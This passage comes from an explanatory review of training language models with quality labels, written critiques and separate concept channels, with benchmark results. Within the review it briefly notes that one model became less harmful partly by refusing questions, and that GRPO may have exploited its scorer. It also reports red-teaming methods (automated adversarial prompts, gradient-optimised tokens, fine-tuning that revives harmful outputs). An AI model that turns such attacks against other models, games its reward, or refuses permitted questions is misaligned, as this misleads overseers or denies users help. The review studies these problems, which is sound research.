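| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, with the warning tag | 8.4% |

Most of the improvement came from changes to the data, which lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0% before the tag had any effect. These changes had almost no effect on general ability, since the model trained on the changed data averaged 42.9% across nine standard benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on raw text.

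The researchers also tried ordinary pretraining with the tag added only during the later safety training. About 30% of harmful requests then succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tag was present from the start. They take this as evidence that adding the tag late does not remove bad behavior learned earlier. But the late-tag model also seems to have been pretrained on ordinary data, without the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. If so, the difference in data accounts for some of the gap.

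### What the model has still learned

As with Quark, a model trained with quality labels still learns to produce bad text, and deleting the token that labels that text would not remove what the model learned.

Maini and colleagues found that such patterns can return by accident. Right after safety training, all their models refused nearly every harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless school maths then nearly quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests for the model with ordinary pretraining. The model trained with their full method changed much less but was not immune.

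A user can also bring out bad text without the bad token, because the surrounding words may imply it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the problem with a formula. If f is a label that the model has to infer, then

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

where the sum covers all possible labels. Suppose an insult comes next with a probability of 0.1% on Wikipedia and 5% on a rude forum. If the context leaves a 10% chance that the text comes from the forum, the probability of an insult is about 0.6%. A few forum-like sentences might raise that chance to 90%, and the probability of an insult then rises to about 4.5%. Whoever writes the context therefore has control over the label.

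Supplying the label should prevent this. If the operator specifies Wikipedia, an ideal model uses 0.1% regardless of the earlier sentences. A real network may not learn this, because labels in the training data rarely contradict their context. If 95% of the sentences that follow a string of insults are also insults, only one example in twenty teaches the model to follow a good label over the context.

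Korbak and colleagues tested their models with prompts that another language model wrote to provoke unwanted text. It wrote new prompts in each of ten rounds, using the most successful earlier ones as examples. On toxicity and personal information, models trained with quality labels did up to ten times better on average than ordinary ones. But the attacks were still becoming more effective after ten rounds.

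The worst prompts had very different effects:

| Task | Ordinary model | Labelled model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Higher scores mean more unwanted text. On the last two tasks, the worst prompt for the labelled model scored higher than the worst prompt for the ordinary model. The successful personal-information prompt was a list of made-up email addresses, which a model would naturally continue with more addresses. The Python result is weaker evidence because the score included violations in the prompt itself.

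The position of the good token probably contributed to the problem. In these tests it came before the attacker's prompt rather than immediately before the model's reply. In training, a sentence full of email addresses would normally follow the bad token, so the tests paired the good token with text that rarely followed it.

### A separate channel for the label

In November 2026 Castillo and colleagues proposed keeping the labels out of the text. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has one network that processes the labels and another that generates the text. The text network can use information from the label network at every step, but the text cannot affect what the label network computes.

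The labels describe the content of the next passage, typically about 256 tokens long. To produce them, the researchers ran a separate language model on the training text and used a sparse autoencoder to find recurring patterns in that model's internal activity. They then grouped the patterns into 844 concepts. The operator can ask the model to include or avoid a concept.

The researchers also cut up documents and spliced the pieces together, so that the earlier text would be a poor guide to the next passage. This creates more examples in which the label and the context conflict. The label then carries information that the context lacks, so the model can predict the next passage better by using it.

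To test the method, they asked models to include a given concept in their answers, while attackers tried to remove the concept by adding text to the user's instruction. In one attack, a language model proposed the added text and revised it after seeing the results. In another, the researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The strongest attack used the model's gradients to optimise artificial input tokens directly.

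For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, to follow requests for concepts in its prompt:

| Model and form of request | Concept score kept after written attacks | Concepts removed by the trained attacker | Concept score kept after optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| Pythia-2.8B, instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
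| Pythia-2.8B, list of concepts in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

The 33–42% range covers both Pythia models. Qwen2.5-3B, a more capable model that had no special training to follow such requests, kept only 26% of its concept score after the written attacks.

Pythia and Mancelle differ in more than how they receive the request, so a smaller experiment gives a fairer comparison. Castillo and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks, Mancelle's concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, while the ordinary model's reached at most 0.83. But the ordinary model does not appear to have had labels in its pretraining text, so the experiment shows the combined benefit of early labels and a separate channel, not how much the channel adds to a method like that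 of Korbak and colleagues.

The tests also used concepts in general, not labels for toxicity or quality, so the resistance may not carry over fully to safety. Attacks that directly changed a model's internal values weakened Mancelle about as much as they weakened other models. When the operator sets no labels, the model predicts them from its own text, and Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate those predictions.

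Labelling at this level of detail also takes a lot of computation. The researchers estimate that labelling enough text to pretrain in a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. They instead made nearly ten passes over a small dataset, which they believe is why Mancelle scored slightly lower than Pythia on benchmarks.

### What filtering loses

Perfect filtering would avoid both problems, since a model can't reproduce text that it never saw and that the rest of its data doesn't imply. In practice, filtering also removes useful material, and the 43.8% result for the safest web text shows that it can even make a model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The increase from 38.8% is fairly small, though, and filtering barely changed their benchmark average.

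Filtering also leaves less data, which matters more in long training runs. Cui and colleagues trained models on maths documents with only the top label, the top two labels or the top three. Including documents with lower labels consistently helped. With the top label alone, performance began to fall after about 10²¹ operations, probably because the model had seen the same few documents too often. All three datasets kept their labels, and none included the two lowest groups, so the experiment shows that medium-quality maths text is useful but not whether the worst text is worth keeping.

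The choice between labelling and filtering depends partly on what makes a text bad. A clumsy explanation can still teach correct mathematics, so labelling it keeps useful content that filtering would discard. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even when they are clear, accurate and polite. Labelling them might make the model less likely to offer them, but anyone who found the right prompt or fine-tuned the weights could still get the information. Cui and colleagues accept that filtering can suppress unwanted abilities, and argue for labels only when training aims to improve performance.

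## Several attributes and written feedback as the condition

The judge that Cui and colleagues used rates five aspects of each document, but the label keeps only the overall rating, so the reasons for it are lost. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, describe two replies that both score 0.8, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos. A model conditioned on 0.8 learns to write both kinds, and the operator can't choose between them. With separate scores for correctness and brevity, the operator could ask for either kind. It would be harder to get a reply that is both correct and brief, because neither example is both.

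### SteerLM's seven scores

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, put seven scores into the label: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. Each runs from 0 to 9, and the label is ordinary text that begins, for example, "quality:6,toxicity:0". The method has four steps:

1. A language model learns to predict the seven scores from a prompt and a reply. It trains on Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated.
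2. This model labels all the training conversations, including about 349,000 from a collection without such ratings. Its labels also smooth out differences between strict and lenient raters.
3. A second model learns to reproduce each reply from the prompt and the label.
4. The second model writes new replies under labels with a quality of 9. The first model scores them, and the second trains on them with the scores they actually received.

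The last step resembles a single round of Quark's exploration. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) later dropped the step because it brought minimal gains.

Dong and colleagues tested a model with 43 billion parameters on 80 prompts, requesting 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute. GPT-4 graded the replies, and their total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's. A 30-billion-parameter model tuned by reinforcement learning on Open Assistant reached 94.2%, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the labels because the two models started from different base models.

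The HelpSteer2 experiments of 2024 isolate the labels better. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on two datasets, with and without labels, and report these scores on MT-Bench:

| Training data | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant, of mixed quality | 6.75 | 7.44 |
| Daring Anteater, mostly good replies | 7.96 | 8.17 |

Labels helped more where the replies varied more in quality, which fits Cui and colleagues' small gains on curated conversations.

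### Making replies match the request

Nothing in SteerLM's training checks whether a reply written under a label earns the scores in that label. SteerLM 2.0, the repair by Wang and colleagues, therefore weights sampled replies so that training moves the model towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule. The reward model outputs one number per attribute, so they first spread each number over the neighbouring scores to get p(a | x, y), the probability that a reply earns the requested set of scores a. The weight of a reply is

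w = p(a | x, y) · p(y | x) / q(y | x, a)

where q is the labelled model that wrote it. Suppose reply A has a 60% chance of earning the requested scores, and the labelled model is twice as likely to write it as an unlabelled model. Its weight is 0.6/2, or 0.3. Reply B has a 10% chance, and the labelled model is two thirds as likely to write it, so its weight is 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. At the start of training, the update subtracts an equal share of 0.5 from each, so it makes A more likely and B less likely. Plain imitation would have trained on both.

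This procedure reduces the KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the model. However, Wang and colleagues applied it to only one request, for scores of 4 out of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 on complexity and verbosity. They measured the quality of the replies, not how often they matched the label, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model follows other requests better.

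The comparison with other tuning methods has no clear winner. After two rounds, SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28 on MT-Bench, against 8.13 for PPO and 8.09 for iterative DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, DPO led SteerLM 2.0 by 42.5 to 39.1. The researchers had also used MT-Bench to help choose which version of each model to keep.

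### Combinations that the data lack

Seven scores with ten levels each allow ten million labels, but SteerLM trained on about 400,000 conversations, so most labels never occur. The attributes also rise and fall together. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that either score determines the other. A label with high helpfulness and low correctness must be very rare, and some of the few examples may be rating errors.

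The reply to such a label depends on how the network generalises, as it does for a return that is missing from the data. The network may combine what it has learned about each attribute, or it may follow one score and ignore another. Some requests are also impossible to satisfy, such as one for a full proof of a difficult theorem with the lowest verbosity.

In the fourth step, Dong and colleagues draw labels only from the combinations in their training data. This removes some of the risk, but they pair labels with prompts at random, so a label from a joke may end up in front of a question about medicine. Scoring the new reply and training on its actual scores corrects the label afterwards, as in Quark. Without such training, an operator could at least score several replies and keep the one whose scores are closest to those requested.

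A SteerLM label also has to give a value for every attribute, even if the operator cares about only one. Castillo and colleagues avoid this in Mancelle. Each training label marks some of the 844 concepts as present and some as absent, and omits the rest, so the model learns from incomplete requests.

### From tokens to words

ALT, a method from Abadal Lloret and colleagues, replaces Quark's tokens with phrases. With five phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", the share of prompts with a toxic sample fell from 1.8% under Quark to 0.4%. For Reddit summaries, labels from "Horrible" to "Excellent" raised the reward only slightly, from 3.52 to 3.58, but ALT's summaries did better than Quark's when compared with PPO's.

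The phrases contain no more information about a reply than the tokens do, but a pretrained model already associates "nontoxic" with polite text, whereas it has to learn the meaning of a new token from examples. The summary experiment is stronger evidence than the toxicity experiment because Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained both versions themselves. For toxicity, they compared their model with the one trained by Quark's developers.

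They also compared written feedback with numeric labels in conversations. GPT-3.5 put each reply into one of four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". They trained one model with these phrases and another with SteerLM-style labels such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". With the phrases, the number of harmless and very helpful replies rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones halved. The model trained with numbers also became less harmful, but partly by refusing questions or giving irrelevant answers.

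Training on free-form criticism from GPT-3.5 did not improve the summaries. After six rounds, the reward was 2.82, slightly below the starting model's 2.89, and GPT-4 preferred the new summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time. Abadal Lloret and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory feedback on the same summary, and they suspect that this prevented learning. GPT-3.5 was more consistent when it had to choose its feedback from a fixed list.

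### The feedback-conditional policy

In September 2025, Luo and colleagues did get free-form criticism to work, with a newer critic and on questions that mostly have a definite answer. Their feedback-conditional policy learns the distribution

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

where c is a written critique and p(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic would write it about reply y. This is the formula for reward labels with a critique in place of the label. Luo and colleagues show that it is also the best solution to a KL-penalised problem in which the reward is log p(c | x, y) and β is 1.

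Training starts offline. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes eight answers to each question. The researchers discard questions where all eight are right or all are wrong, then keep one right and one wrong answer to each of the others. GPT-5-nano critiques and scores each answer they keep. The model then learns to reproduce each answer when given its critique followed by the question. The researchers use the scores to collect a pool of positive critiques for later.

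The online stage then follows nearly the same loop as Quark:

| Step | Quark | Feedback-conditional policy |
|---|---|---|
| Label a reply | Token for its rank in the pool | Written critique |
| Request new replies | Best token | Positive critique drawn from the pool of critiques |
| Label the new replies | Score them and re-sort the pool | Write fresh critiques |
| Train again | On old and new replies, with a KL penalty | On the latest replies, without a penalty |
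| Use the model | Best token | Positive critique |

A reply's rank in Quark's pool falls as the pool improves, but a written critique such as "correct but wordy" stays accurate. As with a fixed reward threshold, requesting the same critique in further rounds therefore helps an ideal model only if the critic's judgement is partly random.

Many positive critiques praised conciseness, and repeatedly requesting them made the answers shorter in each round and training unstable. When Luo and colleagues removed critiques that mentioned length from the pool, the answers grew steadily longer.

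### Results against GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models. It samples several answers to the same question and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how its reward compares with the group's average. Luo and colleagues gave it GPT-5-nano's scores as rewards, so both methods learned from the same critic. They also tested filtered imitation, which trains only on correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and three of general reasoning:

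| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Filtered imitation | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtered imitation, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In offline training, filtered imitation beat conditioning on critiques in both areas, much as it matched or beat Decision Transformer on robot data. Most of the improvement in maths came from the online stage. The critique-trained model's final lead over the best GRPO result is 0.3 points in each area, which is best read as a tie. The training schedule made a bigger difference, as its maths average was 35.3% with fewer questions per round and one update instead of four.

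Luo and colleagues say their method needs no verifier, conversion to scores or filtering. But the offline stage required knowing which answers were right, and the choice of positive critiques depended on scores. The maths answers could also have been checked automatically, and GRPO might have done better with exact rewards from those checks than with GPT-5-nano's scores.

The offline model followed its critiques. On the MATH500 benchmark, it answered 68.5% of questions correctly under a positive critique and 17.1% under a negative one. The original model answered 63.8% correctly. Under a critique that mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the offline model's answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under the positive one. Although the model also learned to give wrong answers, training on them therefore didn't stop it from giving right ones under a positive critique.

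During online training, the scores GPT-5-nano gave rose more for GRPO than for the feedback-conditional policy, although the two were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method exploits the scorer less, which is plausible because GRPO's larger score increase did not make it more accurate. However, they did not examine which features of the answers raised GRPO's scores.

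GRPO can also use written feedback. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate people, such as a negotiator or a student who makes a typical mistake. The model writes a reply, a judge scores and criticises it, and the model writes a second reply with the criticism in its input. GRPO compares the first and second replies together and trains the model to produce the better ones. The trained model doesn't need criticism in its input.

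This method averaged 0.726 on ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for ordinary GRPO, and did better on eight of them. Each task had only 100 test examples, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. On a social-skills task, a variant that imitated selected second replies did worse than the full method. Sun and colleagues did not test a model that is given a positive critique when it is used. Their results therefore support adding written feedback to GRPO, but do not show how this compares with conditioning.

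### Do critiques beat labels?

Cui and colleagues compared critiques with their five quality labels in pretraining. A model trained with critiques averaged 55.7 on eight benchmarks, 2.6 points more than one trained with the labels. At inference, another language model wrote the critiques used to condition the model, based on examples from the training data.

Nearly all of the lead comes from GSM8K, the school maths test, where critiques scored 59.5 and labels 41.2. On the other seven benchmarks, critiques led by an average of 0.4 points, and on the harder MATH benchmark they scored 5.1 points lower than labels. GSM8K is also an unreliable basis for the comparison, because the training data included its practice questions and because labelling every document instead of selected sources raised the labels' score to 68.5.

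The wording of the prompt also affects scores. An ordinary model, trained without critiques or labels, averaged 49.6 when the prompt began with a critique of good work and 46.8 in the tests with labels. Training with critiques added 6.1 points to the first baseline, and training with labels added 6.3 to the second. The advantage of critiques may therefore come from a more helpful prompt rather than from training. When training continued on maths documents alone, the best label beat critiques on both maths benchmarks, by 52.1 to 46.8 and 49.0 to 46.1.

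Cui and colleagues expect critiques to improve with rubrics designed for particular subjects, but they did not test longer or more specific critiques.

### Unreliable critics and vague requests

A detailed critique gives the critic more chances to be wrong. If the critic praises the reasoning in a flawed proof, the model learns to produce similar reasoning when an operator asks for good reasoning. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies the quality of feedback as the main limit on such methods. It reports that models trained specifically as critics consistently do better than a general model that judges its own work.

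They also warn that a model trained to follow critiques may follow incorrect ones. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and a user asks for a reply that would earn the comment "correctly finds 12". A model that has learned the conditional distribution well should answer 12, because such a comment usually follows an answer of 12. A general request such as "correct and clear" avoids this problem, but gives the model less guidance.

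Luo and colleagues tested how much vaguer feedback lowers performance by having GPT-5-nano write comments in the style of an ordinary user, for example that an answer looks right and is easy to follow. Training on these comments gave a maths average of 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for a professional reviewer's style under the same settings, and 27.0% for the original model. Feedback from real users may be less reliable than this test suggests, since the same model wrote both kinds of comment together.

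Free wording also allows requests unlike any critique in the data. Luo and colleagues hope that a language model can combine familiar ideas, as image generators can draw a banana surfing on the ocean. A model that has seen "correct but redundant" and "compact but full of typos" might then write a reply that is correct and compact. Their main tests do not show whether this works, because the requests came from the positive critiques collected for training.

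Castillo and colleagues had a related difficulty translating one-sentence requests into settings for Mancelle's 844 concepts. They compared these settings with ones derived from labelled example texts, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Choosing concepts whose descriptions resembled the request scored only 0.03. A correction learned from other concepts raised the score to 0.41.
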